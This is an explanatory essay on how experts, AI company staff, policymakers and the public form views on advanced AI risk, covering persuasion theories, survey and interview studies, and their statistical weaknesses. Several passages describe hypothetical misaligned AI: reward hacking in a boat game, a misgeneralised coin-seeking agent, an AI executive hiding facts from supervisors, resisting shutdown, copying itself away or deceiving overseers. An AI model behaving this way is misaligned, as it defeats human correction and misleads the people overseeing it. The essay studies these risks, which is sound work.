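# How experts, engineers and policymakers form views on advanced AI risk, and which audiences matter most

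## What it means to form a view, and who the audiences are

Advanced AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems much more capable than earlier ones cause very large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The most extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Specialists disagree about how likely these outcomes are, as do the executives who sell the systems and the legislators who may regulate them. Researchers have tried to measure how these people form their views and what changes their minds. People who want more precautions disagree about whether to focus on persuading experts, officials, company staff or the general public.

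### What people fear, and why the evidence is indirect

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Malicious use includes a novice getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, or a criminal using one to break into computers. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that lets them use it, such as one with access to a power grid or a cloud computing account.

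People new to the subject find the tendency the hardest part to believe. It can arise without malice or anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because training had produced a goal that nobody chose. Specialists call such a system misaligned, and the worry is what a far more capable one might do. Some specialists think extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

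The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, because there have been no past catastrophes of this kind to count. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 of these tests. The tests covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other machines). Three of the researchers separately judged whether each test measured the right thing, whether it measured all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. Their overall grade for the evidence was "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of how probable loss of control is. No test scored high on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory, and the two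 tests of autonomous replication gave conflicting results.

Better tests would help, but only up to a point. Uuk and colleagues argue that, for the most dangerous properties, no responsible laboratory may be able to run a realistic test. Testing whether a system would spread across the internet and resist removal, for example, would require letting it try. The 19 studies also cover systems available up to mid-2025, and a weak grade for those does not apply to their more capable successors.

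Even the vocabulary is unsettled. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both name loss of control as a risk developers must address. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. Two people who tell a pollster they fear loss of control may therefore be thinking of quite different events.

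Anyone forming an opinion on advanced AI risk has to rely partly on testimony, which means asking who is giving the warning, what they have seen, and what they stand to gain. Specialists do this too. An expert on computer security, for example, has to take a biologist's word about pathogens. Governments face a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting early and waiting both have downsides.

### The audiences and the channels that reach them

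AI researchers and engineers build and test AI systems in universities, public institutes and companies. Most do not specialise in safety. They choose which problems to work on, and journalists and officials quote them, so what they believe as a group matters well beyond their laboratories.

Staff and executives of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, overlap with the researchers but deserve separate treatment because they see models first and decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Many also own shares in their employer, which is some reason to discount their reassurances, and perhaps their warnings too, since warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

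Policymakers are the legislators, ministers and officials who shape law or government action, together with their staff. Only they can compel a company to act. Few have technical training, and they have to divide their time between AI and other issues such as hospitals, roads and wars. Staff matter more than outsiders tend to assume, because aides often decide which letters a legislator reads and who gets a meeting.

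The general public votes, buys products, joins protests and answers polls. Most people will never read a technical paper on AI. How far public opinion moves policy is a separate research question.

Information reaches these groups through six main channels. The most direct is an engineer's own technical work, such as watching a model cheat on a test. Next is conversation with colleagues, where people learn facts and also which opinions they can hold without embarrassment. Papers and reports reach more people but take time and background knowledge to read. In briefings, an expert or campaigner condenses the material for an official, who can ask questions, but the person giving the briefing chooses what to leave out. News media reach all four audiences at once. Incidents, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI, differ from the other channels because nobody schedules them, though most people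 hear of them through the news.

A messenger is the person or body that delivers a message, as distinct from the channel. A claim about biological weapons may convince a senator if it comes from a general but bore her if it comes from a software company. Framing can also vary, since a speaker can present the same facts as a matter of safety, ethics or competition with China. If a study changes the messenger and the framing together, researchers cannot tell which one caused any effect.

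### Attention, belief, commitment, action

"Influence" covers at least four things. Attention means noticing an issue. Belief means judging it, for instance deciding that the danger is real and large. Commitment means taking a public position. Action means doing something that has consequences, such as casting a vote, spending money, delaying a product or resigning.

Suppose a state senator opens an email about AI and biological weapons and asks her aide for a page of notes. After reading them, she believes the danger is serious, but she keeps this to herself because a company planning a data centre in her district dislikes regulation. A year later, a colleague she owes a favour asks her to sign an open letter, and she does. When a bill on the subject reaches her committee, she is at a school opening and misses the vote. She later votes for a budget that funds an AI testing office, because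 it also pays to repair a bridge.

A researcher who counted opened emails or signatures would record a success with this senator, while one who counted committee votes would record a failure. The budget vote would look like a result of the persuasion, but it was unrelated. People often go through the steps in order, but they skip some and stall on others, and evidence about one step is weak evidence about the next.

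People who study government draw a related distinction between agenda-setting and adoption. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when a government selects one idea over competing ideas and formally makes it policy. Many ideas reach the agenda but are never adopted.

### Who has to be persuaded first

Social scientists had theories about this long before AI became a public issue, and the theories give different advice.

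Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues at Columbia University followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected radio and newspapers to influence voters, but found that many had picked up their arguments from other people. This led them to propose a two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow the news closely, and from them to people who follow it less. Elihu Katz, who wrote a book on personal influence with Lazarsfeld, reviewed the follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis largely confirmed, though considerably refined. Ordinary surveys question people one at a time and so miss who talks to whom, and each study had to find its own way around this problem.

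An opinion leader in this sense is usually a neighbour or colleague whom others consult on one particular subject, and seldom a celebrity. A campaigner who trusts the theory would therefore start with such people in each audience, such as the engineer whose judgment the team respects or the aide who covers technology for a committee. The theory may apply less well now, because Lazarsfeld and Katz studied radio and print, and a researcher's warning can now reach millions of people directly on their phones.

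The political scientist Peter Haas was interested in governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how states work out what they want when a problem is too technical for the people in charge. His answer was the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

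- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy project, presumably undertaken because they think it will make people better off.

The mechanism starts with uncertainty. Officials who faced a possible threat to the ozone layer, one of the cases in the issue, could do little with raw data, so they turned to specialists who could explain what was happening and what would follow from each choice. If those specialists then gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of the routine there. Haas did not think experts always prevail. He drew on John Ikenberry's account, in the same issue, of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts agreed only on matters away from the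 political fight. Haas added that how far states follow such networks still depends heavily on who holds power.

On this theory, the first step is to persuade the experts, help them agree, and get them into government. It is hard to apply to AI because it requires experts to share beliefs about causes. Researchers who specialise in safety may well share all four items on Haas's list, but the wider field does not, if Bengio and colleagues are right about how deeply its members differ over loss of control. A minister who wants to hear from "the experts" must therefore first decide which ones. The theory also rests on a narrower base than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most of the research had covered only groups of scientists and single cases.

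In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon emphasised timing. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes his framework. Three streams run in parallel: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas developed inside and outside government, and politics. Occasionally a policy window opens, giving a short opportunity to join the three. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put time, energy and money into changing the agenda, try to use it by attaching their favoured solution to a problem that is getting attention. According to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window opens because of a new problem, a new definition of an old one, a change of government or a shift in the national mood. It closes when the crisis passes, the problem seems to be fixed, a key person leaves,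 or people can't agree on a single proposal.

Kingdon's scheme gives no audience permanent priority. A public scare or an election can open a policy window, and somebody then needs a finished proposal and access to the right office. Years spent building support among legislators may come to nothing if no window opens, or if one opens before the draft bill is ready. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, connect this with Haas by asking which people work in each stream. They see epistemic communities as the people who define the problem, which would make experts necessary at one point in the process and less necessary at others.

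One weakness of the scheme is that a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed. Scholars have also used the scheme loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, and only 334 that said in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. An earlier review had complained that people who used Kingdon's terms defined them differently.

### Selection effects and comparison groups

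Choosing between these theories takes evidence about who changed their mind and why. Two problems spoil a good deal of it.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who answer, attend or agree to meet differ from those who do not. For example, a survey on AI risk might go to 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 worry about extinction. If 40 percent of the worried researchers reply and 10 percent of the others do, the survey collects 80 replies from each group, and half of the respondents worry about extinction when the true share is a fifth. If the reply rates were reversed, the survey would understate the share instead. A low response rate does not prove that this has happened, since the people who ignore a survey may think much like those who answer it, but it is impossible to know from the replies alone.

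Meetings have the same problem, because legislators who accept a briefing on AI risk were probably already more curious than average. Published experiments have it too. Uuk and colleagues chose their 19 studies partly for their influence on AI safety debates, and they concede that this probably favours striking results, since fewer people notice a test that finds nothing.

The other problem is the study that measures a group before and after some event and credits the event with the difference. Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, give the example of a hospital that puts its trainee doctors through a year-long course on improving the quality of care. Their test scores rise. But the hospital may have run its own quality campaign that year, and the trainees have had a year's more experience. The scores show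 that something changed, and they cannot show that the course changed it. (Bierer and colleagues taught this lesson in a workshop. All 74 people who completed the feedback form said that they could now spot such flaws better. About 120 had attended.)

Studies of persuasion are especially vulnerable to outside events. In 1940, Collier had students read Nazi propaganda, and France fell during the study. The students' attitudes changed, more likely because of the fall of France than the propaganda. People chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average when measured again, even without any intervention. Illness can similarly improve without treatment. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review of depression studies in which patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15 percent before receiving any treatment.

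The remedy is a comparison group, like the waiting list, that lives through the same months without the treatment. Suppose the share of legislators who call AI a serious danger rises from 30 percent before a briefing to 45 percent six months later, while among legislators who had no briefing it rises from 30 to 42 percent. The briefing then accounts for about 3 of the 15 points, provided the two groups were alike to begin with. The surest way to make them alike is to decide by lot who gets the briefing. Haas wanted a similar comparison for his own theory, between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it was not, but no one can assign expert communities to countries by lot.

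## Interviews with 97 machine learning researchers

In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the future of their field. Gates put two arguments for existential risk to nearly all of them and argued back when they disagreed. ChatGPT was released that November, so the interviews show what people in the field thought before chatbots made AI a common topic among the public. Unusually, Gates also wrote to the researchers about five months later to ask whether the conversation had had any effect.

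Gates picked 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The other five were recommended. The invitation did not mention risk, because Gates did not want to attract mainly people who already worried about it. Submitting a paper is a fairly low bar for expertise, and the largest group, 38 people, were PhD students. The median age was 30, and 87 of the 97 were men. About two-thirds worked only at universities.

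### The two arguments and the objections to them

Gates first asked whether AI would ever become general enough to do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, and if so when. Three-quarters said at some point in the conversation that it would. Of those, 32 percent expected it within 50 years and 40 percent in 50 to 200 years, though some people gave more than one answer. Another 22 percent thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how the systems of the time would lead there. Others said that human creativity or biology was special, or that a machine would need a body. Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution. Of the 30 people who said at any point that advanced AI would never arrive, nine also gave a date for it.

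The first of the two arguments was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Suppose a company tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Programmers have to express those wishes mathematically, and the system will pursue whatever they wrote down. In a talk on the interviews, Gates illustrated this with a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded an AI player for points, expecting it to win races, but it found a corner of the course where it could circle forever collecting bonuses.

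The second argument was that such systems will have reason to avoid being switched off or restricted. An AI doesn't need a built-in survival instinct for this, because it can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if it is switched off. If the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, it might send its supervisors a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts. This makes the first argument much more serious, because engineers can normally correct a mistake in a system that doesn't resist correction.

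Opinion split on both arguments. Of the 95 people who responded to the first, 55 accepted it at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 took both sides within an hour. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 accepted it at some point and 51 rejected it, so at least 15 took both sides. Quoting "55 of 97" as the number who believed in the danger would therefore count many people who were thinking aloud.

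Many objectors expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing before release, which is how most software gets fixed. The objection holds for ordinary faults, which testing does catch. But a test can only show how an AI behaves while people are in charge of it, and an AI could behave well until it had a real chance to take control. The Cold Takes blog post *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give his daughters after seeing how they behaved only while he held it himself.

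Some researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and that society copes. Gates saw three differences: most people have much less power than a very advanced AI would, people design AI systems and so have a chance to get them right, and humans resemble each other far more than an AI would necessarily resemble them. The first difference is weaker than it seems, because a large corporation is also far more powerful than any one person, and *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of arguments with counterarguments, notes that the case against misaligned AI also seems to apply to corporations. But corporations consist of people, so Gates's third difference still holds.

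Others said alignment doesn't need to be perfect. This is probably true if people can keep correcting a system after they release it, but not if the system resists correction. So anyone who raises this objection is in effect disagreeing with the second argument.

The most common response to the second argument was that nobody would design an AI's objective that way. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have since worked out a version of this response for imitation learners, which learn to copy human behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six opposing arguments. But companies also train AI by rewarding results, as the boat's designers did, and the paper's conclusion does not cover those systems. Gates also doubted that commercial incentives would lead companies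 to choose safe designs by default.

Nearly as many objectors relied on oversight by humans or by other AI systems, and some said that people could always switch the AI off. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a person might anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere, or deceive its overseer. One interviewee proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down, but Gates thought a system that had to navigate the real world would work that out. In 2022 Gates could not point to any existing system that behaved in these ways. The laboratory tests that Uuk and colleagues graded, some of which looked for self-preservation and deception, came later.

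The pull-the-plug exchange skips a weakness in the second argument, which shows that resisting shutdown would be useful to an AI but not that an AI would do it. More money and power would help most people with most of their aims, yet most people don't devote their lives to acquiring them. The interviews could not settle whether training would produce an AI that resists shutdown because it is useful.

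Gates was most sympathetic to people who said it was too early to tell how future systems would fail. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could have done little about it, because they knew nothing about deep learning. But this objection assumes that advanced AI is far off, and it is weaker if such AI is 10 or 20 years away.

Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought humanity faced other, greater dangers. Russia invaded Ukraine in the middle of the interviews, which Gates thought had influenced some answers. Both views are about priorities, so a researcher could accept the two arguments and still think nuclear weapons deserve the money.

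### What the follow-up found

Seventy-six percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety, and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Gates counted anyone who recognised the term, even if they could not define it.

Fifty-five people discussed whether they would work on alignment themselves. Thirteen were potentially interested, but nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific problem or some incentive. Many of the rest said it wasn't their job, or that they'd need to see examples of the danger in existing systems. People commonly assumed that governments or the leading companies were taking care of the problem.

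On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to ask how the interview had affected them and whether she could share their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed to share theirs. Eighty-two of the 86 replied. Of these, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

The interviewees were not asked which way their beliefs had moved, though people who want to recruit researchers to safety work have found these figures encouraging. Among those who had accepted the first argument in the interview, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else. Some people in the second group may have been persuaded later. Others may have left with a clearer idea of why they disagreed, and they could also truthfully answer yes.

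None of the 12 people who reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview; they had either said no or not discussed it. Of the 13 who had been potentially interested, 11 answered the question about new actions, and none reported any. This may be luck, since all 11 would say no about one time in six if each had the same 15 percent chance of reporting an action as the whole group. It is still a reason not to treat researchers' expressions of interest as a forecast of what they will do.

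The larger problem is that Gates had no comparison group. In April and May 2022, between the interviews and the email, companies published several striking systems, including Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gates noted that Metaculus forecasters moved their estimates for a weak form of general AI earlier in those months. A researcher might well have changed his mind in May because of Gato and remembered the February conversation as the cause. Gates could have checked for this by drawing a second random group from the same conferences and asking them in July how their views had changed since the winter.

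The 51 and 15 percent figures are also self-reports, given to the person who had done the interviewing, and some respondents may have said the conversation was worthwhile out of politeness. Nobody checked how useful the 12 new actions were, and reading one paper would have counted as an action.

Two other figures have a different problem. Gates tended not to ask about working on alignment when someone had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI impossible, and tended not to ask "have you changed your mind?" when someone seemed immovable or frustrated. Of the 58 people who answered the second question, 24 (41 percent) said yes. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the figure for all 97 would be 25 percent. The July email also went to sceptics, so it avoids this problem.

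The analysis also looked for traits that predicted sympathy with the arguments, and researchers at higher-ranked universities seemed more sympathetic. I would not put much weight on that

 result, because the analysis compared about 370 pairs of traits and answers and found 17 that passed the usual test of statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about 18. Five of the 17 involved university ranking, but they were overlapping measures of much the same opinion.

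Arkose, a non-profit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, later repeated the approach on a larger scale, holding one-to-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose reported that 78 percent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement. Only 52 percent gave feedback, so this amounts to about 41 percent of all participants, and they answered straight after the call, before they had time to act on it. Arkose's invitations had a response rate of 2.3 percent. The organisation closed for lack of funding.

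### Which readings researchers preferred

Many of Gates's interviewees complained that the public pictured AI as the Terminator. Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, then ran a small pilot, published as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 people, chosen at random from authors at three major conferences in 2021, read or watched eight items about AI risk. They scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

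Across the three scores, the order from best to worst was:

1. Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI systems change in kind as they grow
2. Vael Gates, the talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman, an essay urging language researchers to engage with safety
4. John Schulman, answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, a short essay from 2014
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on alignment research
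7. Ajeya Cotra, an essay on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. In their comments, they asked for evidence and realism, and objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns, like many people already concerned about AI risk, admired the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. They concluded that material that persuades insiders may not suit machine learning researchers.

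The exact order is less reliable than the general pattern. Readers' average rating for how much they liked each piece was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2 (the typical size of the error from sampling only 29 people). One reader of the study calculated whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and dividing the gap of 0.3 by it gives a t-value of about 1.06 and a p-value of about 0.29. If researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a gap at least this big would turn up in about 29 of every 100 such samples.

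That calculation treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the same people gave both, so a paired test would fit better. It subtracts each reader's score for one piece from their score for the other, so readers who score everything generously no longer add noise. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.2, t would rise to 1.5 and p would be about 0.14. The correlation would have to reach roughly 0.73 for p to drop below the customary 0.05. The averages alone aren't enough to calculate the actual correlation, but Gates and Burns published the raw scores.

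It is also unclear whether readers were reacting to the writer, the content or the order, because all three varied together. Readers could see who had written each item, and everyone got the readings in the same order, with Russell and Bowman first, Carlsmith before Cotra, and Gates and Schulman at the end. A writer's standing in AI doesn't fully explain the rankings, since Gates, who is not a machine learning researcher, ranked second, while Russell, one of the best-known names in AI, ranked fifth. However, readers knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have affected that result.

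People who discussed *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* online raised a more basic objection. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could be an existential risk, so readers may have liked them because there was little to dispute. An essay on an unrelated topic could have been rated highest. Gates and Burns never asked whether a piece had changed anyone's mind, which is what a campaigner would want to know. Another critic complained that the pilot assumed the arguments were correct and looked only for better ways to present them, when knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons for rejecting them.

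### Interviews in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 interviewers were asking about a narrower and more immediate danger, that AI would take over AI research and speed up its own development. Severin Field, who had earlier based the statements in a survey of AI experts on Gates's interviews, spoke to 25 researchers in August and September of that year. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reported that only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. According to its abstract, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted only 14 in the study's own chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk, which is still a majority.

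The difference between those majorities and Gates's figures isn't good evidence that opinion changed, because the two studies recruited participants differently. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They had found many of the 25 through papers or workshops on self-improving AI, or through personal contacts, whereas Gates selected nearly all participants at random.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of how the researchers formed their views. All seven who worked at the leading AI companies told Field et al. that their coworkers regularly discussed self-improving AI, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics described the opposite, and one PhD student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, because people at the companies remembered what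 the models could do two years earlier and which confident objections had since proved false.

The split might exist because company researchers have seen more, because believers tend to leave universities for the companies, or because researchers absorb the sales pitch their employers make to investors. The 25 interviews can't separate these explanations. Gates had found little difference between academics and industry researchers in 2022, with academics slightly more likely to accept both arguments, but that industry group was small and came from many kinds of companies.

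Researchers had also become more specific about what would change their minds. In 2022 sceptics often said they would need to see more progress. In 2025, eight of Field's interviewees named coding ability as a milestone, and several cited measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete alone. One was waiting for AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic has since reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work, and at least collaborating on more than 90 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September company researchers and executives were publicly asking for restraint.

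Concern about AI has not stopped researchers from building it. The writer Jasmine Sun told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had been holding hour-long conversations with researchers at the leading companies about their broad views on AI. These were off the record, which may have made people franker but means nobody can check what they said. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, almost all of them had no idea, and although they admitted that they expected mass job losses, they were carrying on with the work.

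Asking developers what they have done about a risk may reveal more than asking what they believe, because a developer can agree that a risk is important and still be unable to remember a single meeting about it. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked people who develop AI agents to recall the last time their team had discussed a particular risk, and then to rank the risks of their own product and explain the order.

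## Surveys of AI experts and the reasons they disagree

Interviewers can ask researchers for their reasons, but they can only speak to a limited number of people. Surveys reach thousands, and journalists and officials quote the results as what "experts" believe. Two surveys from 2024 produced results that seem to contradict each other, but both may well be right because the questions were different. In one large survey, about half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

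### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025) investigated the reasons for the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He contacted about 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were PhD students. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was also on.

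Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were based on objections in 42 of the Gates interviews. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

He found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

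Field found that answers to some pairs of statements went together more often than chance would explain, but the links were loose. For example, the correlation between thinking AGI too distant to worry about and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that one answer accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the other. Field didn't sort people into two camps, and plenty of respondents must have mixed beliefs from both clusters.

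The average ratings differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
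| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics were almost as confident as safety researchers that AI would have a drive for self-preservation, but far less confident that an off switch would fail.

The averages come from very few people, though. Ten safety researchers and 18 industry staff took part, but every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh and every average for the industry staff is a multiple of one-fourteenth, so only seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff rated the statements. If one safety researcher had rated the off-switch statement 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86.

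Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78), which Field called a consensus. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think researchers should worry about a risk that other people exaggerate. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned also didn't commit respondents to caution, since 51 percent wanted people to build AGI soon or as fast as possible.

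### Whether scepticism comes from unfamiliarity

Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from not knowing AI safety research than from disagreeing with it. He had asked respondents how well they knew various technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Gates's second argument is based on this idea.

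Field's table shows that at least 37 percent of the AI experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, so the 21 percent given in his abstract understates their familiarity with it. The 21 percent are only those who knew the concept fairly well or well. About 16 percent more knew a little about it. The other 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and any in the second group would raise the total above 37 percent.

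A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them didn't know the term for the argument. Similarly, many of the 43 percent who were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation" have probably practised it for years. It is a standard name in machine learning theory for fitting a model so that it makes as few errors as possible on its training examples.

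The correlations behind Field's suggestion are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated and -0.30 with trust in the off switch, so it explains at most 9 percent of the variation in those answers. Correlations were similar for familiarity with scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise systems more capable than people. Familiarity with "the AI alignment problem", the best known of the safety terms, predicted almost nothing. Familiarity with any of the terms had a correlation no higher than 0.09 with agreement that researchers should be concerned. Field marked most of the 15 correlations in his chart as statistically significant, but with 111 respondents a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant by the usual test, and only six do.

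Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. But the first group had only about 20 members, and safety researchers probably made up much of it, since they learn the term as part of their job. The seven safety researchers' average answer was too low for any of them to have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven were in the group, about three of the other 13 or so members agreed, or 23 percent. Excluding the safety researchers would then shrink the gap from 26 points to 18, and the remaining gap would depend on the answers of about 13 people.

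Even a solid correlation wouldn't show which causes which. People who worry about AI read about it and pick up the vocabulary, and a third factor, such as having friends who work on safety, could produce both the worry and the reading. A sceptic could also apply Field's reasoning to his data and reach the opposite conclusion, that concern about AI might stem from not knowing enough machine learning. Familiarity with Markov random fields, a fairly advanced tool for modelling how variables depend on one another, had a correlation of 0.28 with the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation for familiarity with instrumental convergence was -0.14, which was not statistically significant.

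AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has evidence from a much larger sample. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who had thought about this "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If unfamiliarity were the main source of scepticism, the people who had thought about it least should have given a clearly lower probability than the rest.

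Some of Field's respondents clearly had reasons for their views. They may be wrong, but defining terms for them wouldn't change their minds. After reading a passage that predicted rapid progress from past trends, one objected that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a graph like that. Another complained of "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The passages were part of an experiment, and it bears more directly on the unfamiliarity theory because Field assigned them at random. Each respondent got one of four:

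- an excerpt by Stuart Russell summarising the worries about alignment;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies;
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future;
- a WIRED news story about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant, and people who read Aschenbrenner changed their ratings about as little as people who read the news story. Field thought this showed that the two worldviews are robust and that people may get defensive.

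Another possible explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Ratings of whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. If each person's ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two passages would be about 0.23 points. The experiment would then have had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was about 0.64 points or more, which is a large effect to expect from under five minutes of reading. The result doesn't support the idea that information reduces scepticism, but it is only weak evidence against it.

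### What the people who don't reply could change

About 85 of Field's 111 respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, if all of them rated that statement. The views of the other 979 people he contacted are unknown, so agreement among all 1,090 could be anywhere from about 8 percent, if none of those 979 would have agreed, to about 98 percent, if all of them would have.

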